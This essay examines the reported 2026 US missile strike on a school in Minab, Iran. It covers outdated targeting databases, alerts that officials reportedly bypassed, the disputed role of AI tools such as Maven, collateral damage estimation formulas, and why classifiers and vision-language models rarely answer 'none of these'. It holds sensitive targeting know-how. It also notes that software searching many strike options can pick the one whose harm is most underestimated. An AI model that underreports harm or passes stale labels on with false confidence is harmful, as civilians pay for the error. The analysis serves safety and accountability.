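The Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school was next to a naval base of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps, a branch of Iran's armed forces, in the southern town of Minab. On the morning of 28 February 2026, the first day of the war, missiles hit the school during classes.

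The site's history is well documented in satellite images that anyone can check. The school building and the base were once parts of one compound. Just Security reports that between 2013 and 2016 a fence went up between them, the watchtowers came down and three public entrances opened. The school had blue and pink walls and a sports field painted on the asphalt. A Washington Post analysis in The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) dated the separate entrances to between mid-2015 and early 2016, and found an outdoor play area visible on Google Earth as early as 2017. In 2022 new walls separated another building, now a medical clinic, from the rest of the complex. A single record for the whole compound would have become outdated when the school was separated and again when the clinic building was.

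The evidence on the weapon is also strong. The investigative group Bellingcat geolocated video of a Tomahawk cruise missile hitting the base the same day, and the United States is the only party to the war known to use Tomahawks. Accounts differ on the number of missiles. Just Security counts three strikes on the compound, while Crust News' *Hegseth Buries the Minab School Report Until After the Midterms* (2026) says two Tomahawks hit the school.

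The death tolls differ too. Iranian state media reported 182 deaths, 168 of them children and 14 adults, and KSL's *US strike likely hit a school in Iran due to outdated intelligence* gives the same total. Just Security put the toll at 165 or more, and Klare at more than 170. Crust News reports that the Minab prosecutor's final count is 156: 120 pupils, 26 teachers, seven parents, a bus driver, a clinic technician and an unborn child. *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (Erfan, 2026) cites Bloomberg's finding that at least 123 children died. Of the 120 pupils in the prosecutor's count, 73 were boys, though many reports call the school a girls' school.

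#### What officials have told reporters

What went wrong inside the US military is much less certain. The Pentagon has not published its findings, so nearly all of the public account comes from unnamed officials.

In March, The New York Times (2026) reported a preliminary military finding that the United States was responsible for the strike on a school in Iran. Central Command had reportedly taken its coordinates from Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA) data that still labelled the school as part of the base. The same story, which appeared in the Oman Observer as *U.S. at fault in Strike on School in Iran, Preliminary Inquiry Says*, explains that intelligence officers should update old DIA data with images or data from the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency. It adds that Iran's navy had not been a top priority for the DIA, which concentrated on missiles and other countries.

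According to a Los Angeles Times report summarised in The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, an analyst had flagged the change years earlier, in 2019, using a digital intelligence tool with no link to the official target database. The note never reached the commanders. Staff reviewed the building several times afterwards, but nobody updated the database.

That database was MIDB, which dates from the 1980s and still relies heavily on manual entry. Its replacement, the Machine-assisted Analytic Rapid-repository System (MARS), is more automated but years behind schedule. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, pointed out long-standing deficiencies in 2020. At least two other intelligence databases have never been connected to the official one. When asked about these problems, a DIA spokesperson did not directly address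 the flaws or the delay, and referred to the thorough work of the agency's analysts.

The Decoder also cites a New York Times report that the imagery used was seven years old. If so, it dated from about 2019, when the separate entrances and play area had already been visible for at least two years. Newer images would have helped, but someone who looked closely at the old ones could have seen that the building was no longer a barracks.

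In July CNN reported a more serious failure. According to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026), CNN's three sources said that the Pentagon's target-development software contained alerts to re-verify old intelligence, and that senior officials bypassed them for "expediency". Common Dreams' summary of the report says the alerts were about the intelligence behind the target list, which needed a new review. Analysts could not update everything before the strikes began.

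The two reports describe different failures. The 2019 note contained the fact that would have saved the school, but the note was in the wrong system. The alerts reached people who could act on them, but as reported they warned only that the data was old and did not identify the school.

Target vetting, in which intelligence staff check the accuracy of the information behind a target, might have caught the error. The Decoder reports that US doctrine makes vetting optional, although a former senior intelligence official called it unthinkable for a commander to skip it on the first day of a campaign. Central Command reviewed its targets before the war, but it is unclear whether that review included formal vetting.

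A former Pentagon official quoted by TribLive said that people there knew the no-strike list was out of date, and that updates stopped after Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth cut the office responsible. A Central Command spokesman denied reports that the command had only one person on the mission, but gave no further details.

#### Whether AI played a part

Bloomberg reported in September that Pentagon investigators had found that overreliance on AI was one of the causes, along with flawed intelligence, outdated imagery and staffing cuts. According to Erfan's summary, staff relied on an AI targeting system for work that used to take human analysts hours. Crust News gives a similar account of the unreleased report. Both are partisan outlets retelling Bloomberg's work, so their wording deserves some caution.

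Other sources blame people. Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* argues that the military's AI mostly helps to identify unknown or moving targets, whereas the base in Minab was a fixed site that the military already knew about. The New York Times reported that investigators had looked into AI models and other software. It also reported that Claude works with Maven to identify points of interest but does not directly create targets. According to Just Security, officials have said AI was an unlikely cause. Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (2026) reports that Palantir says there is no evidence its software was at fault.

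The blogger dolos, in *27 Years Later, Still Bombing the Wrong Targets*, offers a plausible account of the strike that involves no AI. The whole compound probably had one identification number in MIDB, and planners probably put an aim point on the future school into a contingency plan for war with Iran. The plan then went unused for years, through repeated routine reviews. Dolos infers this from how such plans usually work and does not claim inside knowledge.

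The conversion was finished by 2016 and Project Maven began in 2017, so Maven did not create the original error. It is still unclear whether staff relied on the software for checks that analysts would once have done themselves. Just Security raises the possibility that Maven or a similar tool took in the old DIA label without verifying it and gave it "a false aura of analytical confidence". If that happened, analysts left the record uncorrected and the software made it look more reliable, so both sides of the dispute would be partly right.

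#### The official position

The commander of Central Command said in May that the investigation was "coming to an end", according to Bloomberg Government's *Iranian Girls School Investigation Near End, Centcom Chief Says* (2026). Investigators had already submitted their findings in April, according to an official quoted in a CNN story carried by Egypt Independent, who attributed the delay to the need to examine failures that went back years. In early July the administration had still not directly accepted blame, the Associated Press (2026) reported. Bloomberg reported in October that Hegseth's advisers meant to hold the report until after the midterm elections on 3 November. The Pentagon had still not released it by 26 November, according to Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (2026).

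Human Rights Watch's *Iran* (2026) argued in March that using outdated intelligence showed a failure to take all feasible precautions. In September a UN fact-finding mission found "reasonable grounds" to believe that the United States had committed a war crime, and said the failure to update the database "went beyond mere negligence". The State Department said it did not consider the mission's report credible.

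Just Security agrees that a failure to verify would break the law of war, but doubts that it amounts to a war crime, which requires intent. Its analysis rests partly on the lack of evidence that anyone had specifically warned commanders about the wrong label. The reported alerts complicate this argument but don't clearly refute it, because they warned that data was old, not that a building was a school. They still make it harder to excuse the failure as ignorance.

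### Expiry dates on records

The simplest remedy is to give every record an expiry date. When the date passes, the software marks the record as unverified until an analyst attaches new evidence of what the building is.

The effect of marking a record "unverified" should depend on the type of record. An expired record of a military site should no longer support a strike, but an expired record of a hospital should continue to protect it, because it is dangerous to assume that the hospital has gone. (The 2015 instruction partly does the opposite, since it advises deleting some no-strike records after 12 months of military use.) The analyst should still look for the hospital at a new address, since an embassy or clinic that has moved needs protection where it is now. For an embassy, this might take one phone call to the State Department, and such a call would probably have corrected the Belgrade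 record.

The dates have to apply to individual buildings, not whole compounds. An analyst who checked the naval base in Minab in January 2026 could have correctly confirmed that it was still a naval base. If the school had shared the base's record, that check would have renewed the school's military label too.

Keeping the list current mostly takes analysts' time. If analysts check each of 1,000 records once a year, in rotation, and 1% of sites change each year, about five records will be wrong at any moment. Checking each record every three months reduces that to about one, but takes 4,000 checks a year. At two hours a check, the work grows from roughly one full-time analyst to four or five. That is a small staff for 1,000 records, but 100,000 records would need a hundred times as many analysts, and trained people are scarce. Jack Shanahan, the retired general who once led Project Maven,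 told the Los Angeles Times that as early as 2017 it was hard to find anyone to fill targeting jobs.

Commands can save effort by setting different expiry dates for different sites. A dam can go years between checks, while a barracks on the edge of a growing town may need one every few months. An analyst with 500 expired records may renew them all without looking. Requiring a recent image and the analyst's name for each renewal makes this harder, though the analyst can still attach the image without studying it.

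### Automated change detection

Software can compare new satellite images with old ones and flag changes, such as a new wall, gate or playground, to show analysts which places most need a check. The Decoder reports that some targeting experts also suggest automatic checks against public services like Google Maps. Such checks could have identified the school in Minab, which had had an online presence for years and, according to Reuters, appeared in Iranian business listings.

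False alarms are the main drawback of using a detector to find sites that have changed use. Suppose 10 of 1,000 military sites become civilian in a year, and a detector catches nine of them but also flags 5% of the 990 unchanged sites. It will produce about 59 alerts, of which about 50 are false. An analyst can review 59 sites far faster than 1,000, so the detector is still useful. But when about five in six alerts are false, people start to dismiss them, and they may also become more confident that the one converted site the detector missed is still military.

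Image comparison also fails where nothing visible changes, as with the clinic in the old barracks. Public listings can help there, but they can be out of date, and an enemy can fake them, for example by registering a missile depot as a primary school. An alert should therefore block a strike until somebody has reviewed the site, without permanently changing the site's status. A fake listing would then delay a strike but give the depot no lasting protection.

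None of this helps if the alert goes to the wrong system. In Minab, a human analyst had detected the change by 2019, but no connection existed to put the analyst's note on the target record and keep it there until somebody dealt with it. Such a connection would probably help more than a better detector, but it is expensive and, as the delays to MARS show, slow to build. It also lets errors spread. If one tool wrongly identifies a hospital as a headquarters, every connected database may repeat the mistake, and later reviewers may take the copies for independent confirmation. Each entry should therefore keep its original source and date.

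### Blocking strikes on old data

If CNN's sources are right, the target-development software already warned its users about old data, and they went ahead. A warning leaves the decision with people who may be under pressure to deliver hundreds of targets by morning. A block would hold a proposed target until someone supplied evidence within a set age limit.

For software, the rule might be:

*Block a proposal to strike a fixed site if the newest evidence of what the building is used for is more than 90 days old.*

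The rule uses the instruction's 90-day limit but applies it to the identity of the target, for which the footnote sets no limit. The evidence must also concern the building's use, so a new image that an analyst has used only to measure the roof should not count.

Re-checking old evidence can delay an attack. Suppose a command has 1,000 fixed targets for the first day of a war and the evidence on 300 of them is too old. At two hours each, re-checking them takes 600 hours of work, or about 12 hours for 50 analysts. The command can do this beforehand, start the attack later, or begin with the other 700 targets. Each option has a military disadvantage. A missile battery that survives the first day can sink a ship on the second, and early preparations may alert the enemy.

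This delay is usually acceptable for fixed sites that planners have known about for years, because the building will still be there. It may be too long for a mobile launcher, and an old record of where the launcher parked is no use. The block should therefore cover fixed sites, while moving targets have to be identified from fresh observation.

Some override is unavoidable, if only for troops under fire. But a block that a single click can lift is no better than the alerts that officials reportedly bypassed. A stricter design would require an officer outside the targeting team to approve each override separately and give a reason, and each approval would expire after a few hours. No one should be able to override 300 blocks at once. These restrictions make the system slower and more irritating to use, and in a large campaign commanders will press for a way to switch it off.

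## Estimating harm to civilians near a target

Before attacking a lawful target next to a school, a commander needs a prediction of the harm to civilians to judge whether it would be excessive. A rule about aim points does not provide one. US forces predict the harm through a procedure called collateral damage estimation. The fullest public description of it is a 2015 instruction from the Joint Chiefs of Staff, which later versions have replaced.

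### Five questions and five levels

Staff must answer five questions before any attack:

1. Has someone positively identified the target?
2. Are there protected people or objects, or hazards such as toxic chemicals, within reach of the weapon's effects?
3. Could a different weapon or method reduce the harm and still accomplish the mission?
4. If not, how many civilian casualties will the attack probably cause?
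5. Would the harm be excessive for the expected military advantage, and does a higher commander have to decide?

The analyst who makes the estimate only confirms that somebody else has answered the first question. The analysis then goes through up to five levels:

| Level | What the analyst does |
|---|---|
| 1. Initial analysis | Confirms that the target is valid, checks for civilian uses and toxic hazards, and searches the widest hazard area for anything protected |
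| 2. General analysis | Searches the smaller area that guided weapons would affect |
| 3. Weaponeering analysis | Searches the area that one particular weapon would affect |
| 4. Refined analysis | Considers how nearby buildings are built, and adds restrictions on the use of the weapon |
| 5. Casualty analysis | Estimates the number of civilian casualties |

If the hazard area at one level contains nothing protected, the estimate is "low" and the analysis stops. As far as this procedure is concerned, the attack may then go ahead under that level's restrictions. If the area contains something protected, the estimate is "high". At Levels 1 to 4, the analyst must then continue to the next level, and only Level 5 can produce a final "high". Some targets always need a Level 5 analysis, including dual-use sites and places where the enemy is holding civilians as human shields.

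A strike rated "low" can still hurt people. At the first three levels, the hazard area ends where a person standing in the open has a less than 10% chance of a serious wound. If 30 people stood just outside that line, each with a risk of nearly 10%, about three could be seriously wounded. The published distances are conservative, so the real risk should be smaller. At Level 4, the test becomes damage to nearby buildings, on the assumption that civilians are indoors.

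When time is short, an aircrew or a controller on the ground may make a "field" estimate, typically by voice. The Joint Chiefs call this a degraded mode that can increase risk.

### From floor space to casualties

At Level 5 the analyst works out the floor space of each affected building and estimates what share of it the weapon would affect. A table for the country or region gives the usual number of people per 1,000 square feet in each type of building, with separate figures for day, night and special events. The casualty factor is either 1.0 or 0.25, depending mainly on how exposed the people are. The formula is:

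*Casualty estimate = (affected square feet ÷ 1,000) × population density × casualty factor*

The analyst adds up the results for all the buildings and rounds up to the next whole number. The total covers injuries as well as deaths. Recent observations of how many people use a building should replace the figure in the table.

Suppose that a strike on an army workshop would affect 6,000 square feet of the school next door. During lessons the school has 20 people per 1,000 square feet, and the casualty factor is 0.25. The estimate is 6 × 20 × 0.25, or 30 casualties. It changes if the database describes the building differently:

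| How the database records the building | People per 1,000 square feet | Daytime estimate |
|---|---|---|
| School | 20 | 30 |
| Warehouse | 1 | 2 (1.5, rounded up) |
| Part of the military target | Not counted | 0 |

In every row, 120 people are actually in the affected part of the building. The arithmetic is correct each time, but any error in the building's category carries over into the estimate.

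The last row is zero because a building no longer counts as a collateral object once a command has confirmed that it supports a military objective. If nothing else protected is nearby, the Level 1 search will find nothing and the target will be rated "1 Low", the rating with the fewest restrictions. The analyst never reaches the casualty formula, so the most serious error, mistaking a civilian building for a military one, results in the lowest rating. If planners treated the school in Minab as part of the naval base, as officials have reportedly said, any estimate would have left out its pupils.

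### A threshold for approval

Under the 2015 instruction, the casualty estimate helped determine who could approve a strike. The rules of engagement for each operation set a noncombatant casualty cut-off value. An estimate at or below that value was "5 Low", and one above it was "5 High". A "5 High" strike needed approval from the secretary of defense or the president, unless they had delegated that authority.

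Commands could also use lower thresholds. In an article for Just Security, former military practitioners give the example of a strike that might harm two civilians. Even if the harm is not excessive, the rules may require approval from a one-star commander instead of the lower-ranking targeting team.

The cut-off value was therefore a threshold for approval, not a prohibition, so Gersten could phone General Austin to request a higher one. An estimate below the cut-off did not make a strike lawful. Even with a cut-off of 10, harming eight civilians to destroy one empty truck could well be excessive. Software should use the estimate to select the approver and require that person to record a separate judgment on proportionality.

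The Obama administration's 2013 policy on counterterrorism strikes outside areas of active hostilities was closer to a hard constraint, because it required "near certainty" that no civilians would be killed or injured.

The cut-off also affected when the crew could attack. If the school in the example is empty at night and the cut-off is 10, the analyst can rate the strike "low" on condition that the crew attacks only at night. If the database lists the school as a warehouse, the estimate of 2 is below the cut-off at any hour, so the crew could attack during lessons.

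How well a night-time restriction protects civilians depends on the quality of the information about who is there at night. *Hidden Pentagon Records Reveal Patterns of Failure in Deadly Airstrikes* (Khan, 2021) describes a hospital in Mosul that the US military took off the no-strike list in 2017, believing that only the Islamic State (ISIS) still used it. A week before the strike, analysts had seen images of children there but decided that attacking at night would resolve the concern. The strike killed four civilians and injured six.

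#### The case for and against a number

The Pentagon dropped cut-off values in 2018, and critics of the decision have argued that setting a number makes commanders consider civilian casualties. One argument against the values is that they cause delay. Adams (2017), a US Army major, warned that sending a decision to the highest levels of government could take days when troops had only minutes. David Deptula, a retired Air Force general, told Defense Daily that a cut-off of zero went far beyond what international law requires. He argued that it prolonged the war against ISIS, giving the group more time to commit atrocities, and that such rules encourage fighters to hide among civilians.

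Delay is a serious objection for troops under fire, but the instruction already says the procedure does not limit self-defence. It is a weaker objection for a strike that planners have prepared for weeks. Deptula's argument is mainly about setting the value at zero, and a command can choose a higher one.

Marc Garlasco, a former Pentagon targeting analyst who now advises the Dutch peace organisation PAX, objected instead that a limit on predicted deaths serves little purpose if nobody can trust the prediction. That is a good reason to improve the predictions, but it only weakly supports dropping the limit alone, because commanders also use the predictions to judge proportionality.

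The 2018 change may also have been smaller than it sounds. The practitioners writing in Just Security say that US doctrine no longer uses the term, but that the authority to approve strikes still depends on how many civilian casualties the rules of engagement allow.

#### The French version

French forces use the same five levels but link them more directly to rank. CICDE's *Collateral Damage Estimation* (2014), from the French military's joint doctrine centre, assigns each level its own decision-maker, with more senior ones for higher levels. The defence staff also set the risk to civilians that Levels 1 to 4 may carry, such as 0.1%, 1% or 10%, and can change it by theatre. The American instruction fixes those risk criteria but lets the casualty threshold vary by operation.

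The French document sets no casualty cut-off and stresses that the estimate neither authorises nor prohibits a strike. It also calls for particular effort to estimate indirect harm, for example when a strike on a power plant cuts off a hospital's electricity. The American casualty formula has no term for patients who die from such a power cut.

Neither system solves the problem of a wrongly labelled school. If the database lists the school as part of a base, the strike can get a Level 1 rating, and under the French rules the most junior person with authority to approve strikes would then make the decision.

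### What the estimate leaves out

According to a footnote in the American instruction, most collateral damage incidents result from misidentified targets. McNeal's *The U.S. Practice of Collateral Damage Estimation and Mitigation* attributes 70% of cases to failed identification, 22% to weapon malfunctions and 8% to a deliberate decision that the military advantage outweighed the foreseen harm. The procedure does little about the first two causes, because it takes the identification as given and assumes that weapons work as designed.

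The procedure also leaves out people whose presence nobody can predict with reasonable certainty, such as pedestrians and passengers in passing cars. Khan found that in more than half of the cases the military accepted as credible, one or two civilians entered the target area while the weapon was on its way and were killed. A wider camera view or a second drone might have revealed some of them in time.

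The instruction does not require a casualty estimate for tank guns and many other direct-fire weapons, so software that checks strikes only through their casualty estimates would miss attacks with those weapons.

#### Secondary explosions in Hawija and Mosul

The Joint Chiefs exclude secondary explosions, such as those of stored ammunition, from estimates of civilian harm because nobody can consistently measure or predict them. Commanders are supposed to keep the additional risk in mind.

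On the night of 2 June 2015, Dutch F-16s bombed an ISIS car bomb factory in Hawija, Iraq. According to Airwars, planners had moved the attack to midnight so that fewer civilians would be around. The estimate of civilian harm listed a shed as the only civilian structure at risk, but the bombs set off the explosives stored in the factory. The US military's summary of its investigation, *CIVCAS at Al Hawijah ISIL VBIED Factory* (2015), lists 136 buildings destroyed and another 127 severely damaged. The Intercept (2022) cites researchers who put civilian deaths at 85 or more, while DutchNews' *Defence minister misinformed parliament on bombing of Hawija* (2025) gives an estimate of 70.

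Central Command's chief of targets later defended the estimate as "perfectly accurate" because the method does not account for secondary explosions. This was correct under the procedure's rules. The chief also argued that nobody could have predicted the size of the blast. Sarah Holewinski Yager of Human Rights Watch replied that planners can know that explosives are present and roughly how large an explosion might be. A Dutch commission of inquiry later found that the Netherlands had been aware of the risks. It also blamed poor American intelligence and the fact that the Dutch could not review it, according to Just Security.

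In Mosul on 17 March 2017, an American aircraft attacked two ISIS snipers on the second floor of a building. KPBS (2017) reported that planners expected the bomb to damage no more than 20% of the structure. The Pentagon found that the bomb set off ISIS explosives with at least four times its explosive weight. The building collapsed, and more than 100 civilians died.

Planners made no estimate of civilian harm just before the strike, even an informal one, because the snipers were an immediate threat to Iraqi troops and earlier observation suggested that few civilians were likely to be inside. Bad weather had prevented video surveillance for two days. According to Defense Daily, the investigating officer said that the general who approved the strike would have refused if he had known about the civilians. CENTCOM's *Executive Summary of Army Regulation 15-6 Investigation* nevertheless concluded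 that the strike complied with the law of war. John Emery, a scholar who has written about collateral damage software, called the strike negligent and disproportionate.

Analysts can at least warn in writing that a strike may cause secondary explosions. CENTCOM's *CIVCAS Credibility Assessment Report* (2022), on a 2017 strike, describes an estimate that listed three homes and two sheds within range and included such a warning. But a warning does not change the casualty figure, and leaving the explosions out of that figure has the same effect as assuming they will harm nobody.

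The instruction already handles toxic chemicals better. If the target itself could release a toxic plume, specialists must model the hazard, and the analyst adds their casualty figure to the total. Software could handle suspected explosives similarly, by requiring a rough range of possible casualties and using the high end to determine who must approve the strike. That would send more strikes to senior commanders, including some on depots that turn out to be nearly empty.

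### Do the estimates match the harm?

A 2018 study found that nobody had calibrated the procedure with real-world data to test its accuracy, Defense Daily reported. A Joint Staff study had called for such a test in 2010. Testing could show that the estimates are too high or too low. If they are too high for some kinds of strike, correcting them would give commanders more freedom to act.

The Pentagon said in 2021 that it routinely updated the method with analysis of weapons and strikes. It also said that statistics on a single estimation tool would be impractical because too many factors influence civilian casualties. Larry Lewis, a co-author of both studies, strongly disagreed and pointed to differences between predicted and actual harm. Garlasco said that nobody checks predicted deaths against actual ones, partly because investigations on the ground stopped in 2015. The population figures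 can also be poor. Garlasco's team used old census data for the 2003 invasion of Iraq.

Without a systematic comparison, the best evidence is records of how often strikes harmed civilians. McNeal reports that fewer than 1% of pre-planned operations that followed the procedure caused collateral damage. That figure probably includes only the harm the military knew about, and it leaves out dynamic strikes, which made up the vast majority of the later air campaign against ISIS.

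Khan's investigation for The New York Times covered 1,311 military assessments of possible civilian casualties in Iraq and Syria between 2014 and 2018. The military had judged the reports of casualties credible in 216 of these assessments. Khan's team visited the sites of 60 credible cases. In 35 of them, the team located the exact point of impact and found survivors or witnesses. The team also visited about three dozen sites where the military had rejected the reports or not yet assessed them.

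| Cause | Share of cases in military records | Share of cases at sites the team visited |
|---|---|---|
| Civilians mistaken for fighters | 4% | 17% |
| Civilians not detected | About 20% | 37% |

At the sites the team visited, failure to detect civilians was a factor in nearly three-quarters of civilian deaths and injuries. The sites were not a random sample, so these percentages may not hold for the whole campaign. Still, the findings suggest that the military's records miss many of its errors. An estimation tool calibrated on those records would probably reproduce the omissions.

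The deadliest case was in Tokhar, a hamlet in Syria, where American forces bombed what they believed were ISIS staging areas in July 2016. They believed no civilians were present and expected to kill 85 fighters. A military investigation concluded that between seven and 24 civilians might have died. Khan's team documented more than 120 civilian deaths in four houses where villagers had taken shelter.

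The Pentagon's inspector general was more favourable in a 2021 report, the redacted version of which declared the targeting process sound, according to Khan. The two findings are compatible, because staff can follow reasonable procedures and still make wrong predictions.

A proper comparison is probably less likely now. CERL (2025), a centre on ethics and the rule of law, cited press reports that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth was moving to close the Pentagon's civilian harm programme and its Civilian Protection Center of Excellence. Both would have been well suited to making the comparison.

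### Software that makes the estimate

The US military has used computers to help make these estimates for more than 20 years. Mother Jones' *The U.S. Military's Assassination Problem* (2008) describes Garlasco using a program called Bugsplat during the invasion of Iraq. By 2009, military training included four hours on an automated "wizard", according to the Joint Staff's *Joint Targeting Cycle and Collateral Damage Estimation Methodology (CDM)* (2009). A later tool, DCiDE, became mandatory for estimating harm from physical weapons. The Pentagon then built DCiDE into the Digital Imagery Exploitation Engine, and says this made the process more streamlined and automated.

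In 2021, Central Command told Defense Daily that these tools needed direct input from trained analysts, and that the methodology itself was neither an algorithm nor a computer program. Public accounts don't make clear how much of the estimating newer AI systems such as Maven now do.

Automating the formula's arithmetic changes little, because a person can do it by hand in seconds. Automation matters more when software also supplies the inputs. A vision model might outline the buildings, identify which is a school and look up the density. If the same model also identified the target, a single mistake can affect both the identification and the casualty estimate. A model that mistakes a school for a barracks will propose the school as a target and then estimate zero civilian casualties there, which a reviewer may take as independent confirmation.

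Software can also hide uncertainty. Suppose a model gives the building in the earlier example an 80% chance of being a warehouse and a 20% chance of being a school. If the software keeps only the more likely label, it reports 2 casualties. The probability-weighted average is 0.8 × 1.5 + 0.2 × 30, or 7.2, and the estimate for a school is 30. With a threshold of 5, the first figure leaves the decision with a junior officer, while the other two send it to a more senior one. The software should show both possible labels and ask someone to find out which is right, because the average doesn't match the expected casualties for either a warehouse or a school.

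The chief of targets in the Hawija case wrote that staff had spent hours "working and reworking this target just to make the CDE 'executable'". Some reworking is desirable, since answering the third question means looking for less harmful options. But software can quickly try thousands of options, and the one with the lowest estimate may just be the one whose harm is most underestimated.

Suppose 50 options would each harm 10 civilians, and the estimates are off by up to five in either direction, at random. The lowest of the 50 estimates will usually be close to 5. The software will recommend that option and report about half the real harm, even though the estimates are right on average. A second estimate from separate data, made after the software has chosen an option, would reveal much of this error. If the second estimate uses the same faulty building records as the first, it will repeat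 the error.

Automation could also improve the estimates. The Joint Chiefs call them "perishable" because people move and buildings change use. An analyst may have time to make one estimate in the morning, while software could repeat it whenever new information arrives, right up to the strike. Garlasco worked with an American university on tools that would use combined mobile phone data to show when people were in an area. Such data could replace an old census figure with a nearly current count, but it would miss people without phones and could fail when the network goes down. A fall in the number of active phones should never lower an estimate by itself, because the people may still be there.

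## Building protection into the model through its training data

A vision model that labels a school as a barracks can spoil both the choice of target and the estimate of harm, so engineers may want to correct the model itself. They do this mainly through the data it learns from. Training data exclusion sounds like a single measure, but it can mean four different things:

1. Leave hospitals in the training images, but never label one as a target.
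2. Remove every image that contains a hospital.
3. Label hospitals as a class of their own, so that "hospital" is one of the model's possible answers.
4. For a language model, filter out texts about attacking protected places, or train the model to refuse to help with such attacks.

Every targeting model needs accurate training labels, which includes never labelling a hospital as a target. That accuracy depends on where annotators get their labels. If they had taken them from the official database, they would have labelled the school in Minab as part of a naval base, and the model would have learned that naval bases can have a painted sports field. A stale record can therefore cause errors in both the target file and the model.

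### A classifier that has never seen a hospital

Removing hospitals from the data seems safer still, but it can make the model more likely to treat one as a target.

Suppose a classifier has only three classes: barracks, depot and headquarters. It computes a raw score for each class and converts the scores into percentages with a formula called softmax:

*Share of a class = e^(its score) ÷ the sum of e^(score) over all classes*

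A classifier receives an image of a hospital with long ward blocks. It scores the image 2 for barracks, 1 for depot and 0 for headquarters. The exponentials of these scores are 7.39, 2.72 and 1, which add up to 11.11, so the classifier returns 66.5% barracks, 24.5% depot and 9.0% headquarters. These three shares always add up to 100%, so the classifier cannot give any other answer.

Softmax also discards the overall level of the scores, because it uses only the differences between them. Scores of −8, −9 and −10 therefore give the same percentages, and a building that looks nothing like any of the three classes can also come out as 66.5% barracks.

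A command could ignore any answer below 90%, which would save this hospital. But a military hospital with a wall and a guarded gate might score 5 for barracks and 1 and 0 for the other two classes, which softmax converts to a 98% probability of barracks.

Detectors that search a whole image usually have a "background" class for everything unlabelled. A detector learns to treat hospitals as background, and so leaves them off the list of targets, only if engineers keep them in the training images without labels rather than removing them. But the hospitals are then missing from the map too, so an analyst estimating the harm from a strike next door gets no warning that one is there.

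### Letting the model answer "none of these"

Open-set recognition is the ability to reject objects that belong to none of a model's classes. Scheirer and colleagues introduced the problem in 2013, but target recognition researchers were slow to take it up. *Open-Set Automatic Target Recognition* (Safaei, VS and colleagues, 2022), written partly at the US Army's research laboratory, noted that existing target recognition algorithms assumed the same classes in training and in use, and were not robust to new ones.

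The usual method adds a second number, *s*, which measures how unfamiliar an image looks, and a threshold, τ:

*If s is at most τ, answer with the highest-scoring class. Otherwise answer "unknown".*

There are several ways to compute *s*. One uses the highest softmax percentage, which is the same for raw scores of 2, 1 and 0 as for −8, −9 and −10. Another, the energy score, is computed directly from the raw scores and differs between the two cases. Others measure the distance between the new image and the training images.

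Bhatti, Karakay and colleagues (2025), in *Open Horizons*, compared four such methods on small pictures. They trained classifiers on planes, cars, birds, cats, deer and dogs, then added unfamiliar pictures of frogs, horses, ships and trucks. When they set the threshold to reject 95% of the unfamiliar pictures, the best combination of image encoder and scoring method also rejected about 38% of the familiar ones. With an older encoder, the same scoring method rejected 85% of the familiar pictures.

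In a town with 100 military buildings of familiar types and 1,000 schools and clinics it had never seen, a model that matched the best of these results would pass 62 of the military buildings and 50 of the schools and clinics. Nearly half of the buildings it passed would be protected, even though it had correctly rejected 95% of the protected ones. Pictures of frogs differ too much from satellite images for the exact figures to carry over, but the problem arises wherever protected buildings greatly outnumber military ones.

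Some results on military sensors are better. *JointHRRP-Net* (2026) describes a network that identifies targets from radar echoes under jamming. It accepted 99.75% of targets from known classes. For a randomly chosen pair of one known and one unknown target, it would rate the unknown one as less familiar about 91% of the time. However, a threshold lenient enough to accept nearly every known target will also accept more unknown ones than a stricter threshold would.

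Performance also depends on what the unknown objects are. In *Adaptive Residual Transformation for Enhanced Feature-Based OOD Detection in SAR Imagery* (2024), researchers trained a network on radar images of five types of military vehicle and tested it on five others. They warned that good detection of one set of unknowns does not guarantee good detection of another. *Electromagnetic Scattering Kernel Guided Reciprocal Point Learning for SAR Open-Set Recognition* (2024) used seven known types and three unknown ones from the same collection, and every method did worse once unknown types appeared. Because the unknown vehicles came from a collection of military targets, neither experiment is much evidence of how these methods would handle ambulances.

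Overhead images of land and buildings seem to be harder. *HyperImageNet* (2026), a benchmark of aerial images that record many wavelengths for each pixel, has a task with 32 classes, including "unknown". The model tested on it had an average F1 score of 35.94%. F1 combines the share of objects a model finds with the share of its answers that are right.

#### Models trained on the whole internet

A vision-language model learns from huge numbers of captioned images, which almost certainly include hospitals. Many of these models can still mislabel a hospital, because they classify an image by comparing it with a list of names that the user supplies. If "hospital" is not on the list, the model returns another name from the list.

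In *Open-Set Recognition in the Age of Vision-Language Models* (2024), Miller, Sünderhauf and colleagues tested each image twice, once with the right name on the list of possible answers and once without it. With the threshold set to keep 95% of the correct answers, about half of all the answers that passed named something not in the picture. A much longer list did not help, because the models then confused more of the names with one another.

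Newer models that can discuss an image in ordinary language have a similar weakness. *Investigating Length Bias and Robustness in LVLMs for Multiple-Choice Question Answering* (2026) tested models on identifying birds and dogs from four options, of which only "none of the above" was correct. When the options left out the names of the species and breeds, Qwen2.5-VL-7B was right 3% to 4% of the time and InternVL 2.5-8B 18% to 34%. Random guessing would score 25%. *When No Answer Is Correct* (2026) reports that video models stayed almost as confident when the options no longer included the right answer, and almost never pointed out that it was missing unless prompted to consider that possibility. The paper suggests that training on multiple-choice questions may have taught them always to pick an option.

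Larger models also rarely decline to answer unanswerable questions. Madhusudhan, Yadav and Lacoste (2026), in *Knowing When Not to Answer*, made questions about images unanswerable, for example by masking part of the picture or adding a contradiction. On science and engineering questions, Claude Sonnet 4.5 declined 1.2% of the unanswerable ones and GPT-5 declined 4.9%. A prompt that spelled out consequences for wrong answers raised these rates to 41.7% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 37.2% for GPT-5.

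Adding a second agent to check the answers raised Claude's rate to 82.9%, but its accuracy on answerable questions fell from 60.7% to 38.2%. The successors to both models may do better. Madhusudhan and colleagues think the remedy is to train models to abstain, since neither better prompts nor more agents solved the problem.

The models were also more likely to decline when evidence was missing than when it was damaged or contradictory, in which case they tried to reconcile it. That is a bad tendency in a targeting model. If an old record labels a site "barracks" and a new image shows a playground there, the safe response is to stop and ask.

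### Giving hospitals their own class

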